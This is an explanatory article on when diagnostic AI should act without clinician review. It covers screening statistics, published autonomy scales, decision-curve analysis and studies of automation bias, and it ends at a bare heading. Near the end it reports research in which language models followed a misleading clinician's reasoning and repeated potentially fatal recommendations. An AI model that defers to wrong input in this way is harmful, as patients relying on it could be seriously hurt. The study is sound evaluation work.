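# Autonomous AI in preventive diagnosis: when it should act without clinician review

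## What it means for AI to diagnose without clinician review

Autonomous diagnosis is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to test a person for a disease and issue a result that takes effect before any clinician has checked it. The best-known example is an eye test for people with diabetes. A staff member at a general practice photographs the back of the patient's eye, software analyses the photograph, and the patient learns whether to see an eye specialist without a doctor first looking at the picture. Most medical AI is assistive instead. It might mark a suspicious spot on a scan or give a probability, which a clinician considers before deciding anything.

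Few autonomous systems exist, but regulators have approved some. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), the eye test just described, and ChestLink has European approval to write reports on normal chest X-rays.

### Testing people who feel well

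Much of the interest in autonomous diagnosis concerns screening, which means testing people who have no symptoms of the disease. Screening differs from diagnosing a patient who comes in with a complaint. A man with a cough and unexplained weight loss already knows something is wrong. His doctor can consider his history and an examination alongside any test, and if the X-ray looks clear, he still has the cough and so comes back.

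Screening usually starts with an invitation. Most people who accept do not have the disease, and the test result may be the only information anyone has about them. If the result wrongly clears a woman of breast cancer, she has no symptom to bring her back, and her next test may be years away. Doctors call a cancer found between screenings an interval cancer. If the result is wrongly positive, a healthy person faces worry, more tests and perhaps a biopsy. Even a correct positive can do harm, because some disease grows so slowly that it would never have troubled the person. Finding such disease is called overdiagnosis, and treating it causes side effects without any benefit.

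A sick patient may reasonably accept a fair number of false alarms, since the alternative is an unexplained illness. A healthy person has less reason to accept them, because without screening they would have carried on as before. Screening benefits the few who have the disease, but everyone screened risks an error.

### The basic test statistics

Take 1,000 people in an imaginary screening programme. Ten of them have the disease.

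| Test result | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Negative | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 891 of 990, also 90%.

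Those figures describe the test. A person holding a result wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the chance that a positive result is correct, and here it is 9 in 108, about 8%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the chance that a negative result is correct: 891 in 892, or 99.9%. So a test that is "90% accurate" in both senses gives eleven false alarms for every true one. The general formula is

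PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

and it makes plain how much depends on prevalence. Move the same test to a hospital clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. It now gives 180 true positives and 80 false ones, and the PPV rises to 69%. The NPV slips to 97%. Nobody has touched the software.

Sensitivity can also change in practice. Patients with symptoms tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, so a screening device's sensitivity may be higher when measured in a hospital than when used for screening.

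A high NPV can be especially misleading when few people have the disease. If 990 of 1,000 people are healthy, a program that cleared everyone without analyzing the images would have an NPV of 99% and a sensitivity of zero. Judging whether a system can safely clear people therefore requires knowing its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it catches.

The table leaves out two complications. First, many systems produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which it counts as positive. A lower cut-off might catch the tenth case but produce more than 99 false alarms. Second, some people's images are too poor for the system to give a result. If fifty of the 1,000 people are in that group, somebody has to retest or refer them, and a sensitivity calculated from the other 950 leaves out any disease among the fifty.

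### Autonomy depends on what happens next

These statistics don't show whether a system is autonomous. Two hospitals could run identical software with identical accuracy, one with clinician review and the other without. Saenz and colleagues contrast two chest X-ray tools. One shows a radiologist the probability that the image is abnormal. The other picks out normal X-rays and issues the reports itself, without a radiologist, though it could be using the same analysis as the first.

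A diagnosis is autonomous if the result takes effect for the patient before a clinician has checked it. A nurse may take the photograph and a doctor may hand over the printout, but neither act is a check on the result. By this definition, autonomy depends on how people use the software, so a hospital can change whether a diagnosis is autonomous without changing the code.

*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, a paper by Abramoff, Tobey and Char that the maker of LumineticsCore carries on its website, defines autonomous AI differently, as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes the medical liability. The first part agrees with the definition above. The second is better read as a view about who should answer for errors, since a system whose maker disclaimed all liability would still be acting on patients without review.

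Autonomy can also cover only some patients. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024), a study of European patients' rights, describes a semi-automated arrangement in which software sorts images into positive and negative and shows a health professional only the borderline ones. The arrangement is partially autonomous because a clinician decides the borderline cases, but all other patients receive the software's result without clinician review.

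### Referral, clearance and treatment

What an unreviewed result sets in motion matters as much as the lack of review.

In autonomous referral, the AI alone sends a person for further tests or care. For example, a patient with a positive result from LumineticsCore goes to an eye specialist for an examination. In the imaginary programme above, 108 people would be referred to a specialist, 99 of them with nothing wrong. The unnecessary referrals would take time and money and cause anxiety, but the specialist would have a chance to correct the AI's error.

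In autonomous clearance, the AI alone declares a person free of the disease and ends the episode of care. ChestLink is the clearest example. It autonomously reports only normal X-rays, and *Beyond autonomy* (Durak, Medetalibeyoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first autonomous medical-imaging AI with European certification. One of the 892 people with a negative result has the disease, and there is no later appointment where a clinician could notice it. That single error may do more harm than many of the 99 errors in the row above.

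The eye test also gives negative results, so the same device can refer some patients and clear others. An argument for letting it refer patients does not necessarily justify letting it clear them.

In autonomous treatment, the AI acts on the body. Van Kolfschooten gives the example of insulin delivery. Existing automated pumps calculate a dose from what patients enter about their food and exercise. An AI version would combine sensor readings with data from a fitness tracker, the phone's location and hand gestures, learn the person's habits and deliver insulin accordingly. Van Kolfschooten says full automation of this kind is not yet entirely possible. If it becomes possible, a wrong dose will enter the bloodstream without the patient seeing a specialist first.

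### The published scales

Several groups have tried to grade autonomy more finely. Their scales use similar words for rather different things.

The most consequential definition is probably the one that governs billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set that US doctors use to describe their services to insurers, and an appendix to it sorts AI software into three classes. In the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), assistive software detects relevant data, augmentative software analyses or measures something, and autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion. A physician must interpret and report the output of the first two classes but not of the third, which the appendix illustrates with a retinal imaging code, 92229. This division suits insurers because it shows whether there is any physician's work to pay for. The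 number of codes classified under the scheme has grown from one, when the CPT Editorial Panel first considered it in 2021, to 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

The panel revised the text in May 2026. The current version, the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, divides the autonomous class into three levels:

- Level I: the software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific action, and a physician or other qualified professional must use judgment to implement or reject it.
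- Level II: the software's recommendation goes ahead unless someone stops it, and there must be a reasonable opportunity to do so, for instance after an alert.
- Level III: the software starts the action automatically, and it continues unless a professional intervenes. Physicians review performance, typically over many interventions.

Level I is odd because software is assistive in the ordinary sense of the word if a physician has to accept or reject its every recommendation. The reason is that the appendix defines "automatically" to cover only the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. The class therefore describes how the software reached its conclusion and leaves open who acts on it. Richard Frank, a member of the panel, seems to have held the same view when he said, in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, that autonomous devices would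 remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician".

Levels II and III do count as diagnosis without clinician review, but their wording doesn't make clear how long a reasonable opportunity is or whether anyone must be on duty when the alert arrives. The levels also suit software that starts something, such as a treatment or a referral. They are harder to apply to software that clears patients, because it is hard to say what "intervening" would mean once a patient has gone home with a normal report. The boundary between classes has also moved. The 2025 text gave a "likelihood of pathophysiology" as a possible autonomous conclusion, whereas the revised text lists "likelihood of" among the phrases that assistive software may use.

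Bitterman and colleagues proposed a different scale in 2020, adapting the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact*, a paper on responsibility for AI errors, lists the five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system's level depends on who monitors events and responds to them, whether a back-up decision-maker is available, and how narrow the system's setting is. This scale is closer to what matters for a patient because it defines the levels partly by whether there is a human back-up.

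It is unclear what counts as the top of the scale. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* classifies IDx-DR as fully automated, presumably because no clinician helps read the images. But Bitterman and colleagues reserved their fifth level for systems that could work alone in any medical setting, which they thought unlikely to be safe in the near term. IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of photograph, so it falls far short of that level. The scale combines independence with breadth, and a device can be highly independent but very narrow.

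The comparison with cars is also weak because a driver who takes over from the machine can see the road, while a radiologist who is the nominal back-up for a clearance system sees only the images that the system passes on. Those do not include the images it has wrongly classified as normal.

*When Doctors and AI Interact* raises the more general objection that "autonomy" is hard to define when an algorithm depends on the many people who contributed to its instructions. That is true, and it matters for deciding whom to blame, but it is less of a problem for a definition based on review. The programmers made their choices before the patient arrived, and the patient wants to know whether anyone looked at this particular result.

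The newest scale comes from *Large language medicine* (2026), an article in *Frontiers in Science* led by Ahmad Guni and Hutan Ashrafian of Imperial College London. It separates what an AI does (describing, diagnosing, predicting and so on) from how independently it operates, a distinction the billing classes only partly make. According to the publisher's summary, *Medical AI could move from treatment to prevention* (2026), "advisory" tools supplement a clinician's judgment without being part of the workflow, "co-pilot" tools share tasks with a clinician who stays in control, and "navigator" systems work with minimal human oversight.

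"Minimal" could mean anything from a doctor checking one result in fifty to a manager reading a quarterly report. The step from advisory to co-pilot depends more on how closely a tool fits into daily work than on who decides. The summary lists personalised treatment, remote monitoring and robotic surgery among the areas where navigator roles are expected to emerge. It omits screening, although the diabetic eye test already works without a clinician's reading.

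### Two hard cases

If a clinic's rules require a doctor to sign every AI result, and the doctor signs them all without opening the images, the AI is still formally assistive. The law may well treat it that way. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the radiologist responsible for the final decision when he or she confirms or rejects an AI's suggestion. Ungureanu, Matei and Malita (2025), in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, similarly leave the final decision with the radiologist, who must validate the result.

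A doctor's signature counts as review only if the doctor's involvement could have changed the result. Otherwise the diagnosis was autonomous, no matter who is legally responsible for it. A similar problem arises in European data protection law, which, as van Kolfschooten explains, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a doctor signs a result without reading it, whether this right applies depends on how "solely" is interpreted.

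Most real clinics will fall between careful reading and blind signing. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* calls the danger supervisory neglect, in which clinicians who could intervene fail to do so. One way to detect it is to count how often the clinician overrules the machine. In the imaginary programme, 99 of the 108 positive results are wrong. Some of those would fool any reader, but a doctor who signed all 108 without a change was almost certainly not reading them. The same count is little help in checking whether the doctor read the 892 negatives, because only one is wrong and even a careful reader could leave almost all of them unchanged.

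The other hard case is software that only changes the order in which clinicians read images. Saenz and colleagues mention a program that triages patients by checking CT scans for a blocked large vessel, a cause of stroke. US Medicare agreed in 2020 to help pay for such software. If the program only moves suspicious scans to the top of the list and a clinician still reads every scan, it is assistive by the definition above, because no diagnosis takes effect without review.

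However, the new order takes effect without review, and waiting can harm patients. Imagine a department that reads 100 images a day and has 1,000 in the queue. A patient whom the software wrongly places last waits ten days. That delay hardly matters for a slow-growing cancer, but for a stroke the clinician's reading comes far too late to protect the patient. If new images keep going to the top of the list and the lowest-ranked ones go unread for months, or if a manager decides that images below a certain score need no reading, the software is clearing patients on its own.

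## How to weigh the benefits of autonomy against its harms

Letting an AI diagnose without clinician review can help patients if more of them get tested, or get tested sooner, but it can harm them if the AI makes errors that a clinician would have caught. Several groups have published criteria for deciding when the benefits outweigh the harms. Most of these are lists of factors to consider, and users still have to weigh the factors themselves.

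### What the published criteria require

The best-known list comes from a 1968 World Health Organization monograph by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner, which sets out ten principles for deciding whether to look for a disease in people without symptoms. The disease should be an important problem, with a recognisable early stage and a course that doctors understand. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the public. The cost should be in proportion to other medical spending, and the search for cases should continue over time.

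Only two of Wilson and Jungner's ten principles concern the test itself. Better software may make a test more accurate or cheaper, but it can't supply a treatment, which they thought was perhaps the most important requirement. They gave the example of lung cancer, which mass chest X-rays found early. In at least one survey, patients found this way fared little better than those who came in with symptoms. On that evidence, a perfect AI reader of those X-rays would have found more cancers but saved few lives. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization’s Public Health Paper-34*, compared the principles with lists from the 1950s and found that every set included treatment, facilities, a suitable test and public acceptance.

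Abramoff and colleagues wrote rules specifically for autonomous AI, covering its effect on patient outcomes, its validation, the reference standard (whatever a trial takes to be the true diagnosis), its design, its use of data, and who accepts medical liability. They use the rules to explain why the US regulator authorised the diabetic eye test developed by IDx, which helped fund the work. The rules are therefore a good account of how one device gained authorisation, but it is less clear which devices would fail them.

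In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that the AI decide some cases alone, a clinician decide others alone, and a clinician decide the rest after seeing the AI's output. The choice for each case depends on six factors: the type of task, the patient's clinical context, the stakes of the decision, the AI's confidence, where the AI tends to fail, and where humans tend to fail.

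One example is COBIx, a program that sorts bowel biopsies into normal and four kinds of abnormal. If COBIx is confident that a biopsy is normal, and the doctor who examined the bowel with a camera also saw nothing wrong, the program could issue the report alone. If the camera examination was abnormal, a pathologist reads the slide however confident the program is. A pathologist also reads biopsies from patients whose transplant history raises the possibility of graft-versus-host disease, a rare condition that COBIx has not learned to recognise.

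The camera examination makes this scheme much safer, because it is separate evidence about the same bowel. Screening rarely offers anything like it. For a healthy person with one image on file, the decision to trust the AI may rest largely on the AI's own confidence, and Jia and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident. They are careful about the gains too. Some 30–40% of large-bowel biopsies are normal, but those are probably the quickest to read, so removing them saves less time than the percentage suggests. Trainees would also lose the easy cases from which they learn what normal looks like. (The paper is wrong on one point: it states that regulators had approved no device for autonomous use, although the eye test received its US authorisation in 2018.)

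Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, offer clinicians a simpler rule based on a traffic light. Drafting a patient leaflet is green. Risk alerts and diagnostic suggestions are yellow, which means a human must review them. Autonomous diagnosis is red, and clinicians should avoid it "without formal evidence and governance". That is a sensible default for a busy doctor hearing a sales pitch, but it leaves open how much evidence would be enough. It also sorts tools by type, so an AI that replaces a specialist gets the same color as one used where there is no specialist. The article's list of seven questions comes closer to weighing benefits against harms. The questions include what the tool is compared with, how it performs on outcomes that matter to patients, and what happens when it is wrong.

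### Following 1,000 people through two systems

Suppose 1,000 people are due for a test and 10% of them have the disease. A health service could offer either an AI test without clinician review, which would reach 80% of the 1,000, or appointments with specialists, which would reach 50%. The AI's sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% come from the trial that supported the diabetic eye test's authorisation. The other figures are illustrative, including the specialists' sensitivity and specificity of 95% each.

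| Outcome per 1,000 people | AI alone | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 800 | 500 |
| Cases found | 69.8 | 47.5 |
| False alarms | 67.0 | 22.5 |
| Cases wrongly cleared | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| Cases never tested | 20 | 50 |

The specialists are more accurate, but the AI finds about 22 more cases because it tests 300 more people. If each tested 500 people, the AI would find 43.6 cases and the specialists 47.5. The AI has to test about 545 people to find as many cases as the specialists find in 500.

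Finding a case helps only if the person then gets treatment. The specialists' patients are already in the right clinic, so we can assume that all 47.5 are treated. The AI's patients have to make another appointment, and some won't keep it. If fewer than about 68% of them get follow-up (47.5 ÷ 69.8), the AI leads to fewer treated patients than the specialists do, even though it finds more cases.

Experts disagree about how to value a positive test that leads to no follow-up care. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, asked 14 US specialists in fields such as ophthalmology, bioethics and patient advocacy about a trial of the eye test in young people. A few panellists thought such trials might waste resources that could do more to improve access to care. Others saw value in diagnosis even without follow-up, and one argued that finding gaps in treatment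 requires diagnosing as many people as possible. The arithmetic above gives an untreated diagnosis no value, which is about right for someone who never gets care but too low for someone who gets it a year later.

The panel recommended that trials check whether patients can obtain care after an AI's recommendation. In *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a commentary on the study, Sullivan (2026) also proposes that each site document its capacity to take referrals before the trial enrols anyone.

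False alarms use up that capacity. In the example, the AI refers 137 people, and 67 of them, almost half, don't have the disease. Wilson and Jungner accepted a fairly high rate of false positives in screening but wanted very few false negatives, because a missed case could be a disaster for the person. The burden also depends on what the specialists would otherwise be doing. If they would have examined all 500 people themselves, the AI cuts their load to 137 appointments. If they would have seen only patients with symptoms, all 137 are extra work.

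The AI also wrongly clears about 10 people, against 2.5 for the specialists. It leaves fewer cases untested, 20 against 50, so fewer people with the disease go undetected overall. But being wrongly cleared may be worse than being untested, because someone with a clear result may put blurring sight down to age when an untested person might book a test. In one of the lists that Schielen reprints, M. S. Blumberg wrote in 1957 that a false negative does less harm if the person will be screened again soon and the disease is slow and not infectious. The same ten errors are therefore more serious in a programme that tests people once than in one that tests them every year.

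### The threshold for a referral

Whether 22 extra cases are worth 44 extra false alarms depends on how bad a needless referral is compared with how good a needed one is, which the counts don't measure.

Take one person whose chance of having the disease is p. Call the harm of a needless referral H and the benefit of a needed referral B. Referring this person brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

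p = H ÷ (H + B)

and at any higher chance of disease the referral does more good than harm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%. Odds of 1 to 9 mean that the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

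B depends on the treatment. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that is meant to prevent heart attacks but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only people whose risk is above 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. Wilson and Jungner's insistence on treatment also follows from the formula. If there is no treatment, or patients can't get it, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so no test result could justify a referral, leaving aside any value in simply knowing.

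*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, objects that H and B are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply that a test is useless for making decisions without some threshold. If a program puts a patient's risk at 40% and nobody can say whether that is high or low, the number doesn't help. They suggest checking a range of reasonable thresholds to see whether the answer changes.

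I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but autonomy makes the problem harder.

A doctor can use a low threshold for a young parent who is desperate not to miss a cancer, and a higher one for an elderly man who dreads the biopsy. Autonomous software normally applies its developer's chosen threshold to every patient. That threshold implies a value for H ÷ B, and a patient who would have chosen a different value has no clinician to tell.

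The threshold also works only if the AI's probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would not change the ranking of patients, so the area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, would stay the same. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might well skip the biopsy.

### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis uses the threshold to put cases found and false alarms on one scale. Its formula for net benefit is

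Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is now the threshold. The last term, p ÷ (1 − p), equals H ÷ B. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate: an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars has to convert one currency before working out the profit, and here the formula converts false alarms into the equivalent number of cases found. The analysis then compares the result with two simple alternatives, referring everyone and referring no one.

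The formula covers people who take the test. To compare systems that reach different numbers, multiply each result by the share of people reached. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one case found, and the example gives:

- AI alone: 0.8 × (0.0872 − 0.0837 ÷ 9) = 0.062
- Specialists: 0.5 × (0.095 − 0.045 ÷ 9) = 0.045

The AI's result is equivalent to finding 62 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms, and the specialists' to finding 45. Referring all 800 people without testing them would have no net benefit, because the harm from the 720 needless referrals would equal the benefit from the 80 needed ones. The AI does better than the specialists until a needless referral does about half as much harm as a needed one does good, a threshold of 33%. That much harm seems unlikely for an eye examination, but it might not be for a risky biopsy.

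Net benefit assigns zero to a person whom the AI wrongly clears, the same as to a person who was never tested. If false reassurance does harm of its own, that harm has to be subtracted separately. The AI wrongly clears about 7.7 more people than the specialists do, but its net benefit is about 17 cases higher. Each false clearance would therefore have to do more than twice as much harm as a needed referral does good to eliminate the AI's advantage.

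That margin is much less comfortable if some patients go untreated. If only 80% of the AI's true positives get treated and its false alarms do as much harm as before, its lead shrinks from 17 cases to about 3. False clearances can then eliminate the lead even when each does less than half as much harm as a needed referral does good. Although 80% follow-up is well above the 68% calculated earlier, and a moderate amount of false reassurance might be tolerable if everyone got treatment, the two together could make the specialists the better choice.

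### Why a high NPV proves little

Developers often report the negative predictive value of systems that clear people. It is nearly always high, but it can be high simply because the disease is rare. In a screening programme where 7 in every 1,000 women have cancer, clearing everyone gives a value of 99.3%, and clearing 600 of the 1,000 at random gives the same value on average.

A better measure is the share of all cancers that the system sends home:

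Share of cancers missed = (1 − NPV) × share of people cleared ÷ prevalence

If an AI clears 600 women with an NPV of 99.8%, it misses 1.2 of the 7 cancers, or 17%. At 99.9% it misses 0.6, or 9%, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in NPV doubles the number of missed cancers. The AI in the earlier example produced the more informative result, because its NPV was 98.5% when clearing all 800 people there would have given 90%. Its NPV is still lower than random clearance would give in the cancer programme.

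Under the threshold formula, clearing someone makes sense if their remaining risk, 1 − NPV, is below p. When an AI clears an image that a radiologist would otherwise have read, it saves a few minutes of the radiologist's time. H is therefore far smaller than for a needless biopsy, and so is p. Suppose a health service would accept 2,000 extra readings to find one more cancer. Then p is 0.05%, and the NPV has to exceed 99.95%. The NPV is an average over everyone cleared, so a small group, such as women with dense breasts, could have a much higher risk even if the NPV is high enough.

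### What the AI is compared with

The AI in the example finds 70 cases and raises 67 false alarms, but whether anyone should use it depends heavily on the alternative.

If people would otherwise go untested, the AI finds 70 cases that would have been missed. Using it is then worthwhile if there is somewhere to refer people, false reassurance does little damage, and a needless referral does no more harm than a needed one does good. If specialists would reach half the population, the AI is the better choice as long as the people it refers reliably get follow-up care. If specialists would reach the same 800 people as the AI, they are the better choice, because they would find more cases (76) and raise fewer false alarms (36).

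That last comparison is realistic, because a clinic could put the same camera in the same general practice and send the photographs to a specialist to read. Reach would improve just as much, since the improvement comes from the camera's location. The only benefits due to autonomy are those that come from not using a reader, such as a lower cost or a result before the patient goes home. A quick result might be worth a good deal. If waiting for the reader's report reduced the follow-up rate among positive patients to less than 92% of the rate among the AI's patients, the AI would lead to more treated cases (69.8 ÷ 76 is about 92%). But a trial that compares an AI in general practice with appointments at a distant hospital can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of moving the camera.

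The specialists' accuracy is also an assumption, and the assumed figure may be too high. A panellist in the study by Nichol and colleagues noted that the eye test was evaluated against a reference standard based on clinical outcomes, and indicated that the AI was more accurate than a human clinician. If the specialists in the example caught only 75% of cases, they would find 37.5, and the AI would find more disease even if both reached the same number of people. The follow-up rate at which the AI's advantage disappears would fall from 68% to 54%.

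An AI's accuracy in detecting one disease doesn't measure the other things a clinician does. Sullivan gives the example of papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve that a doctor might notice while checking for diabetic eye disease but an AI trained only on that disease might miss. Sullivan therefore argues for comparing whole pathways of care, including waiting times, completed referrals and the functions the AI doesn't replace.

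Comparing AI with "no test" can also set too low a standard. Some panellists worried that AI would create a lower tier of care, in which well-off patients see an ophthalmologist and poor ones get the software. A few thought an AI need not match an ophthalmologist to be valuable. Either view can be reasonable, depending on the circumstances. In a district with no eye specialist, insisting on specialist accuracy would leave people untested. But if the district could afford a remote reading service, the lack of a specialist is partly a decision about money, and "no test" understates the care patients could have had.

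Finally, the AI alone could be compared with the same AI plus a clinician who checks its results. Abdelqader and colleagues regard comparing clinicians with and without AI support as often the right test of a tool, but autonomy calls for comparing the AI with and without the clinician's check. Reach, equipment and software can then be the same on both sides, so that only the effects of the check differ. If checking corrects more errors than it introduces, that benefit has to be weighed against the delay, the cost and any patients lost while they wait. If it corrects no errors, it has these drawbacks without the benefit.

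## Does clinician review make an AI result safer?

Requiring a clinician to check every AI result sounds like an obvious precaution. The argument for it needs four premises:

- Reviewers notice when the AI is wrong.
- When reviewers overrule the AI, they are right more often than wrong.
- Review prevents more harm than its delay and cost cause.
- Reviewers keep the skill to judge the AI while they work beside it every day.

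### Noticing the AI's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

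| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors working with AI, cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those from systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the readings. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists may take more care with real patients, but they have less reason to stay alert if they see a wrong suggestion once a month than if they see one in every three or four cases.

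Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, an experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases, but that group provided only 30 readings with AI and 30 without.

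Unlike a false mark, a missed disease gives the reader nothing on the screen to examine and reject. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But missed disease is the main danger in autonomous clearance, and the readers seem to have become worse at catching it when the AI marked nothing. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, imagine a busy session in which the AI marks nothing on a mammogram, the radiologist quickly signs it off as negative, and a small tumour goes unseen.

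Training may not solve the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. The doctors given deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course might still have helped somewhat. In a separate experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

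### Overruling the AI correctly

A reviewer can also change a right result into a wrong one. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers correct a share c of its errors but spoil a share s of its correct results. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > s × (1 − e)

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers correct half of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if they change fewer than about 2.6% of its correct results to wrong ones. This becomes harder as the AI gets more accurate. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave a wrong grade almost 18% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. At the rates in that experiment, they would improve on the AI only if it was wrong in more than 28% of cases. The break-even point for deciding whether to recall a woman is probably much lower, since many disagreements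 over BI-RADS grades would not change her care.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. They saw either the image alone or the image with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

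Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, the reverse of automation bias. They also treated it as independent of their own assessment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

If a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before an X-ray, the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist then sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI reacts to the same shadow. If the radiologist counts the shadow twice by multiplying the odds by four again, the estimate rises to 64% without any new information about the patient. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its benefit, but only double counting can make a radiologist do worse with the AI than without it.

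Something similar may happen when AI makes doctors more confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, those who changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. Those who changed the grade itself gave that reason about as often as they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

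Some doctors trust AI too much and others too little. These findings are compatible because in both cases the doctor has trouble telling which of the AI's outputs are wrong. One weakness of the chest X-ray experiment is that it defined the right answer by combining five specialists' opinions, so a radiologist who saw something the specialists missed would have received a lower score.

Hospital records show how often radiologists overrule AI, but not how often they are right to. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs, taken before and after a US health system introduced AI. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second. They might have learned which positive results to trust, or they might have stopped checking. Some radiologists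 rejected half of the positive results, while others rejected almost none.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at later scans, but only 3.8% of patients had another within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, neither a radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked. Without a reliable later diagnosis, a count of overrides can't show that patients are safer when a doctor disagrees with the AI.

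Doctors helped the AI even less in a trial of general diagnosis that Sánchez describes. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a large language model. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 92%. Written cases favour a language model, since someone has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down.

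Language models add a further difficulty because the clinician can also influence the AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model listed possible diagnoses on its own, then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. When an expert's reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they copied it. When the reasoning was misleading, they listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o listed it 29.8 points less often.

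The misleading clinician also recommended some harmful next steps, including ones that expert raters considered potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning set to high. The exchanges were simulated, and developers have since released newer models. Still, a doctor who tells the AI what they suspect and then hears it agree may not have received a second opinion.

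### Delay and cost

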